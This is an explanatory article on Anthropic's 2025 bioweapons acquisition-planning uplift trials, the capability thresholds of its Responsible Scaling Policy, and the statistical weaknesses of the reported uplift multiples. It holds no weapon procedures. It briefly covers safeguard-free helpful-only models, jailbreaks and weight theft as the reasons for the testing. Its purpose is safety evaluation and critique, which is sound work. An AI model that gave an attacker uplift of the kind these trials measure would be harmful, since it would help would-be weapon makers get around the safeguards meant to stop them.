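# Anthropic's 2025 bioweapons acquisition-planning uplift trials and the ASL-3 decision

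## Background: the capability threshold and the idea of an uplift trial

In early 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, ran controlled trials to find out how much its models would help people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. Participants had up to two days to write a complete plan. Some had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefense specialists at Deloitte then scored the plans, which nobody carried out. Anthropic needed the results because its own policy allowed it to release a new model with ordinary protections only after showing that the model fell well short of giving serious help to would-be makers of such weapons. Participants with Claude scored higher on average than those without it, though every plan still contained critical errors. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4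 under stricter protections as a precaution.

Few developers had published anything similar. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and has an entry only for Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the biological tests at eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which mentions a trial Meta had run with its earlier Llama 3 model.

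### The policy and its threshold

Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary public commitment, in September 2023. Version 2.0 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024) took effect on 15 October 2024 and was in force when the company assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first of the three models in these trials. Two revisions followed, on 31 March and 14 May 2025, before Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out, but neither changed the decision rule.

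The policy sets Capability Thresholds in advance. Each is a level of ability at which a model would become meaningfully more dangerous under the existing protections. For each threshold, Anthropic names the Required Safeguards that it must then have in place. It groups these safeguards into AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. Each standard includes deployment measures to prevent users from misusing the model and security measures to prevent theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that would let someone run the model without Anthropic's controls.

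Until Claude Opus 4, every Anthropic model ran under the ASL-2 Standard, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests and securing the weights against opportunistic theft. Under the ASL-3 Standard, deployment measures must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security measures must stop most non-state attackers, including criminal hacking groups and terrorist organisations. Since version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the levels have described sets of safeguards rather than models, so a model can run under ASL-3 protections even if no one has established that it is dangerous enough to need them.

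The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) uses the label CBRN-3 for the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons threshold that triggers the step up from ASL-2. A model reaches this threshold when it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds in obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons. The company gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. The 2024 version has the same definition without the label. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, which Anthropic added in March 2025, concerns substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes.

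The threshold concerns novices because there are so many of them. A model past CBRN-3 could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace.

The word "significantly" in the definition is hard to interpret, and Anthropic has not published a way to measure it. In a note to the 2024 policy, the company says it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a list of particular capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections. It treats the list as sensitive and plans to share it with bodies such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Outside readers therefore cannot check a model against the threshold itself and must rely on published proxies such as the trial scores.

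The RSP has a rule for cases where it is unclear whether a model has crossed this loosely defined threshold. Anthropic can keep a model under ASL-2 only if it shows that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Otherwise, it must treat the model as having crossed, upgrade to the ASL-3 safeguards, and check that the model does not need anything stricter. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic restated that the higher standard is required both for models that reach a threshold and for models it has not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one.

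To make that showing, Anthropic has to map the most likely and most consequential threats, run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and allow for what a realistic attacker could get out of it with expert prompting or some additional training. It also makes an informal forecast of how much further training and better techniques might raise the results before the next full round of tests. These steps are meant to leave a safety margin, since someone might modify or steal the model in the months after testing. The size of that margin is a matter of judgment. The first version of the policy specified a sixfold buffer, but Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise one.

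Anthropic anticipated this outcome in a footnote to the 2024 version, which allows for a "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction, and so applies the stricter safeguards anyway. Claude Opus 4 was the first model it handled this way.

Anthropic has since restructured the RSP. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In version 3.4, dated July 2026, much of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a series of Risk Reports, and the notes on ASLs are in an appendix.

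### Ruling a model out, ruling it in

Because the policy asks for evidence that a model is safely below the capability threshold, Anthropic mostly built tests to supply that evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which describes Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and their safety testing, distinguishes between rule-out and rule-in evaluations. Rule-out evaluations are meant to show that a model is below a capability threshold. If the model misses the performance target, Anthropic concludes that it does not yet have the capability. Rule-in evaluations are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, and they set a higher bar by requiring consistent, reliable success at tasks that would themselves be cause for concern.

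A high score on a rule-out test does not show that a model has the dangerous capability. A model that cannot answer questions about routine laboratory procedure is unlikely to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work, but one that answers them all might still be a poor guide, because the work requires much that the questions don't test. Epoch AI interprets the standard biology benchmarks the same way. It considers a poor score a good sign that a model adds little risk, but calls a high score "highly ambiguous".

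Rule-out tests are also more practical. Anthropic describes rule-in evaluations as much harder and more complex to carry out, since they typically involve trials with human participants. The decision does not depend on rule-in evaluations, because under the RSP, failing to rule the capability out is enough to require the stricter safeguards. Demonstrating the capability would not change the required standard.

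The acquisition-planning trial fits awkwardly into this division. It has human participants and a long task, features Anthropic associates with ruling in, but the company used it mainly to decide whether it could rule ASL-3 out, and chose cautious cut-offs for that purpose.

### Uplift and what it is measured against

Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with an AI model than with only ordinary tools. A model gives no uplift by reciting a page from a public textbook that the person would have found in five minutes, though the transcript may look alarming. A model might make a large difference without revealing anything secret, by sorting good sources from bad ones.

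Measuring uplift requires a control group, which in these trials had only basic internet resources. Anthropic divides the average score of the group with the model by the control group's average and reports the result as a multiple. In a hypothetical trial where the control group averaged 20% and the group with Claude averaged 40%, the uplift would be 2×.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains why the company chose the internet as the point of comparison. A model's usefulness has to be judged against the most easily accessible alternative, which for a person without training or contacts is a web search. Much of the information on the web is contradictory or misleading, and no website helps a reader who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. A capable model might make up for these weaknesses, and the trials were meant to measure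 whether one does.

In the RSP, Anthropic compares what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve using the online resources available in 2023. It assumes that they have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic says the fixed 2023 baseline lets it see how much risk the current generations of frontier models are creating. If each generation helped a novice slightly more than the last, and Anthropic compared each one only with the previous year's tools, no single release would look serious, even if the total increase were large.

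Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison is hard to make in practice and offers it to clarify the concept. A control group tested in 2025 searches the 2025 web, and anything useful that has appeared there since 2023 would tend to raise the group's score and shrink the measured uplift. The time limits also differ, since the threshold concerns people with up to a year to invest and the trial participants had at most two days.

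The participants with Claude used a helpful-only model, a version with its harmlessness safeguards removed, rather than the product sold to the public. Anthropic uses such versions where they are available so that refusals do not interfere with the test, according to its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. Otherwise, a model with extensive knowledge that refused to answer would score the same as one without that knowledge.

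The RSP requires this kind of testing because refusals can fail. Someone may find a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model past its safeguards, or may steal the weights and remove the safeguards. The trials therefore measure how much the model could help without safeguards. They don't measure how much help a malicious user would get from the released product, which depends on how well the safeguards work.

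### Between a quiz and an attempt

Anthropic wants to know whether a novice with a model could get through the entire process, from first idea to usable weapon. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's report on its new safeguards, describes such processes only in general terms, as knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive and prone to failure, often with one or more bottleneck steps. The specialists Anthropic consulted stressed that a model would do most of its harm through repeated assistance over a long period. A single dangerous fact matters much less, and the ASL-3 deployment measures do not try to block every one.

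Each component test covers only one part of such a process, a single skill or piece of knowledge that a harmful project would need. It might consist of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, open questions that experts mark by hand, or a task that the model carries out with software tools. Developers can easily repeat many of these tests on every new model and compare the scores over time. But the tests present problems that someone else has already identified and stated clearly. A novice with a real project has to work out which problem comes next, describe it to the model in usable terms, and notice when the answer is wrong. High scores on all the component tests therefore do not establish that anyone could put the parts together.

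No responsible organisation can test uplift directly by letting people try to make a biological weapon. Researchers can instead have volunteers practise harmless laboratory procedures that require similar skills, but such studies are slow and expensive. Epoch AI points out that a laboratory study may overstate uplift if its tasks are too simple or if it gives participants equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain. It may also understate uplift, because a real attempt could last much longer and involve more determined people.

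A written plan falls between these kinds of evidence, and producing one does not involve handling anything dangerous. The participant has to cover the whole route and make the steps fit together, and the grader can look for the point at which the plan would fail. Because a person writes the plan, the score also reflects how well someone without specialist training can use the model, which no test of the model alone can measure. A plan is therefore a better proxy for the threat than a quiz, and Anthropic presents it as evidence about whether a model's knowledge is useful in practice.

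A written plan describes work that nobody has done. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios" and says they omit access to materials, the persistence of the actor, and tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is practical laboratory know-how that is hard to put into words or learn from text. An experienced biologist may recognise from the look of a sample that a reaction has run long enough, or know a step that everyone in the laboratory performs but no protocol mentions. A planner can write down the correct procedure without this know-how, and a grader who has only the document cannot tell whether the planner has it.

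How much that weakens the trials depends on how large an obstacle tacit knowledge is, and specialists disagree about this. Those Anthropic surveyed generally considered it important, though some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated. Epoch AI distinguishes the physical skill that people acquire only by doing, which text-based trials cannot capture. Its analysts suspect that sceptics give this skill somewhat too much weight, since expert virologists do not seem to consider it substantially more important than other bottlenecks. They add that not all tacit knowledge is physical, so very high benchmark scores should still matter somewhat to anyone who sees tacit knowledge in general as an important obstacle. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates to the real world. Its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model, and it had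 begun to fund longer studies of laboratory skill.

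## The controlled trials: design and scores

Anthropic ran the acquisition-planning trials in two rounds, one before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and one before it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. Each system card describes the design in a few paragraphs, and a post on the company's website adds some details.

The basic procedure stayed the same. Participants drafted plans for a hypothetical adversary, with or without Claude, and Deloitte's specialists scored them. Both groups could use any software tools they liked, but Anthropic gave them no guidance or hints about tools. In the automated tests of the same models, Anthropic's staff supplied the tools, studied the failures and rewrote the prompts to fix them. Trial participants had to work this out themselves, and might have got more out of the same model with some coaching.

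Scores are percentages, and Anthropic has published very little about what they mean. The Claude 4 system card says Anthropic grades end-to-end tasks of this kind by how close the output comes, "biomolecularly speaking", to a working solution, so a score of 60% does not mean a 60% chance of success. For the earlier round, Anthropic said that an average below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong.

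### The Claude 3.7 Sonnet round

Anthropic reports two controlled trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some participants were Anthropic employees, and the rest came from Sepal AI, a company that finds specialists to produce data and tests for AI developers. Participants had 12 hours over two days.

The Sepal participants averaged 24% ± 9% without a model and 50% ± 21% with a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's employees averaged 27% ± 9% without a model and 57% ± 20% with one, and one employee reached 91%. Anthropic put the uplift at about 2.1×. It does not explain what the figures after the ± measure.

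Anthropic calls this the "within-group" uplift because it compared Sepal participants only with each other and employees only with each other. Employees may differ from outside contractors in education or familiarity with Claude, and a comparison across the two groups would mix those differences with the model's effect. For example, dividing the average score of employees who used Claude by the Sepal control group's average would give about 2.4×.

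The employees scored slightly higher than the Sepal participants both with and without Claude, but the ratio of scores with Claude to scores without it was almost the same in each pool. This is some evidence that the uplift did not depend on the special skills of Anthropic's staff, though not strong evidence, because Anthropic did not publish the size of either pool.

It is less clear which models these people used. According to the system card, the test group had Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its safeguards removed. But a chart caption in Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), posted the following month, states that the Sepal participants had access to two preview versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic describes only one of them, "H-only V2", as designed to be helpful-only and less likely to refuse harmful requests. According to the caption, the employees used either another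 preview version or the latest production version of the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

If some participants used a version that refused some of their requests, their plans may have been worse than they would have been with a fully helpful-only model. In that case, 2.1× would understate the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. Anthropic does not say whether the Sepal group's 50% comes from one preview version or both.

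None of the participants used the released version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic tested six snapshots of the model, saved at different points in its development: an early one with minimal fine-tuning, two helpful-only previews, two release candidates and the final model. Instead of repeating the human trials on the final model, the company checked that that model's results on all the automated tests fell within the distribution of results from the snapshot used in the trials.

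That check would probably have detected a large jump in biological knowledge between the two versions. It is weaker evidence about how well a novice could work with the final model over 12 hours, because automated tests don't involve novices.

Anthropic also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed comparably to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), the upgraded version of the older model. In the March post it wrote more cautiously that in "small experiments" the groups with either model "seemed to outperform" those with only the internet. On this measure, the new model was not clearly more helpful than one already in public use, so help at the 2.1× level did not begin with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparing only the two models would have shown little change and missed the uplift that both gave over the internet alone.

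### The Claude 4 round

For the second round, Anthropic contracted participants from Sepal and Mercor, a company that recruits contractors for AI developers. The published description does not mention employee participants. Participants worked in groups of 8–10 and had up to two days to write their plans.

The participants with Claude used it through Claude.ai, Anthropic's ordinary chat website, much as a customer would, except that their version had no safeguards. They could turn on extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. They also had Research, which lets Claude carry out a series of searches and write up what it finds.

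The control group averaged 25% ± 13%. Participants with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reports the uplift as 2.53× for Opus 4 and 1.70× for Sonnet 4. It gives a single control average for both comparisons, which suggests there were three groups, with 24 to 30 people in total.

The gap between the two Claude groups was 21 percentage points, compared with 17 between the Sonnet 4 group and the control group. Part of the 21-point gap may be because the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot of the model, which Anthropic says was probably less capable than the released version. The released Claude Sonnet 4 might therefore have given more than 1.70× uplift, but Anthropic does not estimate how much more.

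The system card also doesn't identify which snapshot the Opus 4 group used. Its results generally come from the final, deployed model unless Anthropic specifies otherwise, but the trial used a version of Opus 4 without the deployed model's safeguards. Anthropic had several helpful-only snapshots of each model to choose from.

A helpful-only snapshot does not always show the most a model can do. On one of the automated virology tasks, Anthropic's final models scored higher than the helpful-only variants it had tested, despite their harmlessness training. If the same were true of planning, the trial could understate the finished Opus 4's ability.

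Anthropic called the comparison between the two models "initial results" and planned to extend it with further analysis and testing. It did not expect the extra work to change its decision to release Sonnet 4 under the ASL-2 Standard and Opus 4 under ASL-3. Sonnet 4's score, the less certain of the two, supported the lighter protections, although the company also had evidence from expert red-teaming and automated tests.

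Anthropic later reissued the Claude 4 system card with changelog entries dated 16 July and 2 September 2025. The changes were a new footnote, minor formatting corrections and corrected numbers for a coding test. The uplift trial's description, scores and multiples are the same in both versions. The revised card still refers to "initial results" and includes no results from the planned extension.

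### From average scores to uplift multiples

The multiples are ratios of the scores. For the Opus 4 group, 63% divided by 25% gives 2.52, while Anthropic reports 2.53×. For the Sonnet 4 group, 42% divided by 25% gives 1.68, while Anthropic reports 1.70×. Rounding could explain the differences.

A published average of 25% could be anything from 24.5% to 25.5% before rounding, and 63% anything from 62.5% to 63.5%. The ratio between them could therefore range from 2.45 (62.5 ÷ 25.5) to 2.59 (63.5 ÷ 24.5). Since the two Claude 4 groups share a control group, a single control average must produce both multiples. An average of 24.9% would work, because scores of 63.0% for Opus 4 and 42.3% for Sonnet 4 would then give ratios of 2.53 and 1.70.

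The table applies the same arithmetic to both rounds. Its rounding ranges account only for the missing decimals, not for the chance that different participants would have produced different averages.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sepal participants | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employees | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants per group | Not published | Not published | 8–10 | 8–10 |
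| Time allowed | 12 hours across two days | 12 hours across two days | Up to two days | Up to two days |
| Average of control group | 24% ± 9% | 27% ± 9% | 25% ± 13% | 25% ± 13% (same group) |
| Average with Claude | 50% ± 21% | 57% ± 20% | 63% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% |
| Gain in percentage points | 26 | 30 | 38 | 17 |
| Ratio of published averages | 2.08 | 2.11 | 2.52 | 1.68 |
| Range that rounding allows | 2.02–2.15 | 2.05–2.17 | 2.45–2.59 | 1.63–1.73 |
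| Uplift multiple Anthropic reports | About 2.1× | About 2.1× | 2.53× | 1.70× |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic gives one figure for both pools. The separate ratios, 2.08 and 2.11, both round to it.

### What changed between the rounds

The table lists an uplift of 2.1× with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.53× with Claude Opus 4, but the model was not the only thing that changed between the trials, so it may not account for the whole difference.

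Deloitte updated its rubric between the February and May rounds, so scores from the two rounds may not be directly comparable. Under the new rubric, the uplift for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.53×.

The participants also changed between rounds, with Anthropic's employees taking part only in the first and Mercor's contractors only in the second. In the first round, Anthropic reported a separate average for each of its two pools. In the second, it combined the Sepal and Mercor participants and did not say how many from each company were in each group. If one company's contractors were better planners and more of them happened to be in a Claude group, the multiple would partly reflect that difference.

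The time limits may not have been equal, because "up to two days" could mean more or less than twelve hours across two days, depending on how long people worked each day. More time could help either group, since people with only the internet could search and check more, and people with Claude could question it further and correct the plan.

The Claude users in the second round also had Research, a tool that gathers and organises sources. The account of the first round does not mention Research, although Anthropic says that it used extended thinking in all its evaluations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Research could improve a written plan even if the underlying model were no better, so some of the gain with Opus 4 may come from the tool. This matters for measuring how much the models themselves improved, but it hardly matters for judging real risk, since an attacker would use whatever tools came with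 the model.

Anthropic also describes the purpose of the test slightly differently in the two cards. In the February card's list of evaluations, it describes testing whether models help people plan how to "acquire" a biological weapon, while in the May card's list it uses the word "synthesize". Both cards describe the participants' task as a comprehensive acquisition plan, so the difference may only be loose wording. Anthropic has not published the participants' instructions, so readers cannot check whether the two tasks were identical.

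The comparison between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 avoids most of these problems. As far as the published description shows, the two groups had the same time limit, tools, rubric and control group. The main known complication is that the Sonnet 4 group used an early snapshot of the model.

### What Anthropic has not published

Anthropic calls the trials controlled, but it does not say how it decided who would have Claude. Random assignment keeps participants' skill and motivation from being systematically related to their group. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which describes a similar study of GPT-4, reports that participants were assigned at random to the internet alone or to the internet plus the model. Anthropic may have done the same. If it let people choose, or filled one group before recruiting the next, the groups could have differed from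 the start.

Even random assignment would not have guaranteed well-matched groups with so few participants. In a group of eight, one participant who scores 40 points higher than a typical member raises the group's average by five points. Information about the participants' education and experience would help readers judge whether the groups were well matched, but Anthropic has not published that either.

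Anthropic describes the participants as "novices". Elsewhere in the two system cards, in describing a separate set of questions about biological weapons, it uses the term for people with STEM degrees, as opposed to people with degrees in the relevant field. It does not say whether the trials used the same definition. A computer scientist and a recent biology graduate might both count as having a basic STEM background, but they would begin this task with very different knowledge. Anthropic also does not report how much experience the participants had with language models, or whether any of the Sepal participants took part in both rounds and so had practice at the task.

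Anthropic also does not define the "basic internet resources" that the control group could use. By 2025 a web search could return an AI-written summary above the ordinary results, and free chatbots were easy to find. Anthropic presumably barred the control group from using other chatbots, since the comparison would make little sense otherwise, but it does not say so or describe how it enforced a ban. If some people in the control group got help from AI, their average score would probably have been higher and the measured uplift smaller.

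Anthropic does not say whether Deloitte's graders knew which plans came from participants with access to Claude. A grader who knows may expect a better plan and mark it more generously, or may look harder for errors. Even with names and group labels removed, a grader might recognise a language model's style in the text, so perfect blinding would have been difficult.

Anthropic has not published the number of graders or any measure of how closely they agreed. In the Claude 4 card, it warns that scoring on its bioweapons knowledge questions has low reliability because people grade the answers by hand. Grading a long plan requires at least as much judgment as grading an answer to a single question. If two specialists would often give the same plan scores 15 points apart, an average from eight plans would be much less reliable than it looks, unless several people had graded each plan.

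Deloitte staff graded the plans, questioned the models in red-teaming sessions and wrote the knowledge questions. Anthropic does not say whether any individual did more than one of these jobs. If someone did, the results would be less independent, because one specialist's view of what makes a plan workable could influence several of them.

The rubric covers "key steps of the acquisition pathway", but Anthropic has not published the steps, how many points each one carries or how Deloitte changed the scheme between rounds. Anthropic reports one average per group, so readers cannot tell whether Claude improved every part of a plan a little or a few parts a great deal. OpenAI, by contrast, divided its own study into five stages and measured accuracy and completeness, among other things.

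Epoch AI notes that the Claude 4 card does not give the range of possible scores, so a reader cannot be sure that 100% is the maximum. It also could not tell whether the plans had to address access to laboratories and equipment, which many sceptics consider a bigger obstacle than lack of information. A rubric that weighted this obstacle heavily would make the scores a better proxy for a real attempt than one that assumed a working laboratory.

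A good argument for keeping the rubric secret is that a scoring guide listing the steps and common mistakes would help someone write a better plan. Anthropic says it withholds some thresholds and results in this area because they are sensitive, but shares its complete assessment with its external red-teaming and pre-deployment testing partners.

Secrecy about the rubric does not explain the other gaps, such as how participants were assigned and how many graders there were. These details are important for interpreting the trials and seem unlikely to help an attacker. Epoch AI notes that developers often leave such details out of system cards. It adds that AI companies may have an incentive to under-report dangerous capabilities, or to test for them too little, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. Nothing in the published record suggests that Anthropic did this in the uplift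 trials, and it published more about its biological tests than the other developers Epoch AI reviewed. Without the missing details, though, outsiders have to take the quality of the trials largely on trust.

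## What the uplift multiples can and cannot establish

Doubts about how Anthropic ran the trials are one reason to read the multiples cautiously. The multiples are also imprecise because each group had eight to ten people, and Anthropic has not explained the origin of the thresholds it compared them with.

### Anthropic's thresholds

The thresholds appear in the system cards, not in the RSP. Anthropic pre-registered one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, committing before it saw the results that an average score of 80% among participants with Claude would indicate capabilities that call for ASL-3 safeguards. The two groups with Claude averaged 50% and 57%. Both were below that threshold but not below 50%, the level under which Anthropic would suspect errors in several key steps. One employee scored 91%, but the threshold applied to the group's average.

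Anthropic also set two thresholds for the uplift multiple. Further threat analysis suggested that an uplift of 5× or more in a "real-world" trial would mean significant additional risk, while 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic gives no verdict for results in between. It applied similar limits to its written trials and reused the same numbers for the Claude 4 models. Both Claude 4 multiples were under 2.8×, but Anthropic judged Opus 4's too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

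In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic adds a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more as an alternative to the 5× threshold, but does not define the term. It may mean the 80% average from February, or a gain of 80 percentage points over the control group's average. Opus 4 fell short of both, with an average of 63% and a gain of 38 points. One reason to favour the second reading is that if the control group averaged 20%, a perfect score would be both a gain of 80 points and a multiple of 5×. Anthropic does not say whether it had such a control group in mind.

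Anthropic attributes the 5× and 2.8× figures to threat analysis in both cards but does not describe that analysis. It explains only its general approach, which is to study several bottlenecks in obtaining a weapon and estimate how often people would complete the whole process with and without an AI model. The thresholds may come from the probabilistic model Anthropic uses to translate test results into real-world uplift, but the company doesn't say so. It has not published the probabilistic model's structure or inputs, or how much added risk it considers acceptable.

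Readers therefore cannot tell why the lower threshold is 2.8× instead of 2× or 3.5×, or how far it would move if one of the inputs changed. Soon after Anthropic released Opus 4, Epoch AI asked where the numbers came from. The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the broader complaint that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why they think their results indicate safety, even though their models often seem to do well on tests of dangerous capabilities.

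### The ceiling on the multiple

If 100% is the highest possible score, a control average of 25% limits the multiple to 4×, and the participants with Claude would have had to average 125% to reach 5×. Epoch AI pointed out this problem. The February control averages of 24% and 27% limit the multiple to about 4.2× and 3.7×, so no model could have reached 5× in either round unless the scale runs past 100%.

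The 2.8× threshold is attainable but demanding. With a control average of 25%, the group with Claude would have to average 70%, seven points more than the Opus 4 group achieved. The pre-registered 80% would be only 3.2× on the same basis. A model could therefore meet Anthropic's February standard for ASL-3 capability and still be far below the multiple that the company associates with significant additional risk.

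The 5× figure makes more sense for the real-world trial it was meant for. Such a trial would presumably measure how often people succeed, and hardly anyone would succeed without a model. If the chance of success rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, the uplift would be 5× and could still go much higher. A rubric for written plans gives partial credit, so people with only the internet already score about 25%, which leaves much less room for uplift.

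Partial credit also changes multiples that are well below the ceiling. Suppose 10 of the rubric's 100 points reward things any careful person would write down, and everyone in both groups earned all 10. If Deloitte dropped those points, the control group would average 15 out of 90 and the Opus 4 group 53 out of 90. The multiple would rise from 2.5× to 3.5× for the same plans. A ratio of scores has a stable meaning only if zero represents no progress, and outsiders cannot check this without seeing the rubric.

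### How much depends on the control group

Anthropic divides by the control average, so small changes in it have a large effect on the multiple. For different control averages, the table shows the ceiling, the score needed for 2.8×, and the multiple for Opus 4 if its group still averaged 63%.

| Control average | Highest possible multiple | Average with Claude needed for 2.8× | Opus 4 multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
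| 20% | 5.0× | 56% | 3.15× |
| 22.5% | 4.4× | 63% | 2.8× |
| 25% (actual) | 4.0× | 70% | 2.5× |
| 30% | 3.3× | 84% | 2.1× |
| 35% | 2.9× | 98% | 1.8× |

If the control group had averaged 22.5%, Opus 4's uplift would have been exactly 2.8×. In a group of nine, one participant scoring 22.5 points lower would have lowered the average to that level.

The gain in percentage points is less sensitive to the control average than the multiple is. As the control average rises from 20% to 30%, the gain for Opus 4 falls by about a quarter, from 43 points to 33, while the multiple falls by a third. Anthropic publishes the averages, so readers can work out the gain, but it defined its main thresholds as multiples.

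The table also shows that once the control average passes about 36%, even a perfect score gives less than 2.8× uplift. In later trials, people without a model may write better plans because the web has improved, and the threshold could become impossible to reach even as models become more capable.

### How precise the multiples are

A different group of nine people would have produced a different average, so each multiple needs an uncertainty range. The width of that range depends on what the ± figure after each average measures, which is not explained.

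The ± figure might be a standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores spread around their average. It might be a standard error, which describes how far the average would typically move if Anthropic repeated the trial with new participants. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants, so for nine people it is a third as large. Or the ± figure might be half the width of a 95% confidence interval, which is about 1.96 standard errors.

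For a ratio of two averages, statisticians usually calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale, where doubling and halving count as equal changes. The standard error of the logarithm is approximately:

√[(standard error ÷ average, with Claude)² + (standard error ÷ average, control)²]

If each group had nine people and ±13 is a standard deviation, each average would have a standard error of 13 ÷ 3, or 4.33 points. That is 6.9% of the Opus 4 group's average and 17.3% of the control group's, which the formula combines into 0.186. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.365 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 1.44. Dividing and multiplying 2.52 by that factor would give an interval from about 1.75× to 3.6×.

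The same method gives these 95% intervals for each possible meaning of the ± figures:

| If the ± figure is | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A standard deviation | 1.75× to 3.6× | 1.15× to 2.5× |
| The half-width of a 95% confidence interval | 1.4× to 4.4× | 0.94× to 3.0× |
| A standard error | 0.8× to 7.5× | 0.5× to 5.3× |

All three intervals for Opus 4 contain the 2.8× threshold, so the trial cannot show whether Opus 4's uplift was above or below it, whatever the ± figures mean.

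The widest intervals, which treat ±13 as a standard error, are probably wrong. They imply that the individual control scores had a standard deviation of 39 points around an average of 25%, so most of the nine plans would have had to score close to zero and one or two close to 100%. That is unlikely for people who had only the internet, especially since every plan in the trial contained critical failures. The other two interpretations imply standard deviations of 13 and about 20 points, both of which are plausible.

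On both plausible interpretations, the whole Opus 4 interval is above 1×, which is good evidence that the model helped. Determining whether the uplift is above or below 2.8× would take a much larger trial. If ±13 is a standard deviation and the averages stayed the same, Anthropic would need about 110 people in each group for the interval around 2.52× to exclude 2.8×.

For Sonnet 4, the meaning of the ± figures matters more. If they are standard deviations, the interval lies entirely between 1× and 2.8×, so the trial would support both the claim that Sonnet 4 helped and the claim that it stayed under the 2.8× limit. If they mark confidence intervals, the trial alone establishes neither claim, though it nearly rules out the possibility that Sonnet 4 provided no uplift.

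The two multiples also share a control group, so both are too high if that group happened to be unusually weak. Comparing the models directly avoids this problem because it doesn't use the control average. The Opus 4 group scored 21 points more than the Sonnet 4 group, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 32 points if the ± figures are standard deviations and 4 to 38 if they are confidence intervals. The evidence that Opus 4 helped more than the version of Sonnet 4 in the trial is therefore stronger than the evidence about whether either model's multiple is above or below 2.8×.

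These intervals are approximate, and most corrections would widen them. With so few people, the spread of the scores is uncertain. Allowing for this with a t-distribution, the standard tool for small samples, widens the narrowest Opus 4 interval to about 1.7× to 3.8×. The normal approximation is also doubtful for a small control group whose average is near the bottom of the scale, because one high score can pull the average up. Group sizes of eight or ten instead of nine would make little difference.

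The calculation also assumes that participants worked independently. If people in the same group shared ideas, their nine plans would provide less information than nine independent ones. This kind of interval doesn't account for errors that affect a whole group, such as a grader scoring every plan written with Claude too generously.

### The effect of the new rubric

The published record allows one direct check of how much the multiples depend on the rubric. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift was about 2.1× under the first rubric and 1.53× under the updated one. The wording of the Claude 4 card suggests that Deloitte re-marked the existing plans. If so, the multiple fell by more than a quarter with the same model, participants and plans.

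Anthropic did not publish the revised averages, so it is unclear which group's scores changed. The Sepal participants originally averaged 24% without a model and 50% with one. Raising the control average to about 33% would reduce their multiple to 1.53×, as would lowering the Claude group's average to about 37%. The first change would mean that the old rubric scored internet-only work too low, and the second that it scored parts of the Claude-assisted plans higher than the graders later thought they deserved. Both may have happened to some degree.

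Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original 2.1×, Sonnet 4's 1.70× looks like a decline, and Opus 4's 2.53× is about 20% higher. Compared with the new figure of 1.53×, Sonnet 4's result is slightly higher, though the difference is well within the margin of error, and Opus 4's is about 65% higher. The comparison with 1.53× is better because all three figures come from the updated rubric, although the participants and tools still differed between rounds.

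A fixed threshold is harder to defend when the rubric can change. Anthropic kept its thresholds of 2.8× and 5× in both rounds, but the new rubric changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's multiple by almost 0.6, about twice the distance between Opus 4's result and the 2.8× threshold. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's multiple in the same proportion, the result would have been about 3.5×, above that threshold. This conversion is crude, because it would require an average of about 87% with Claude if the control group still averaged 25%. Still, a change of rubric could be enough to move a model across the threshold.

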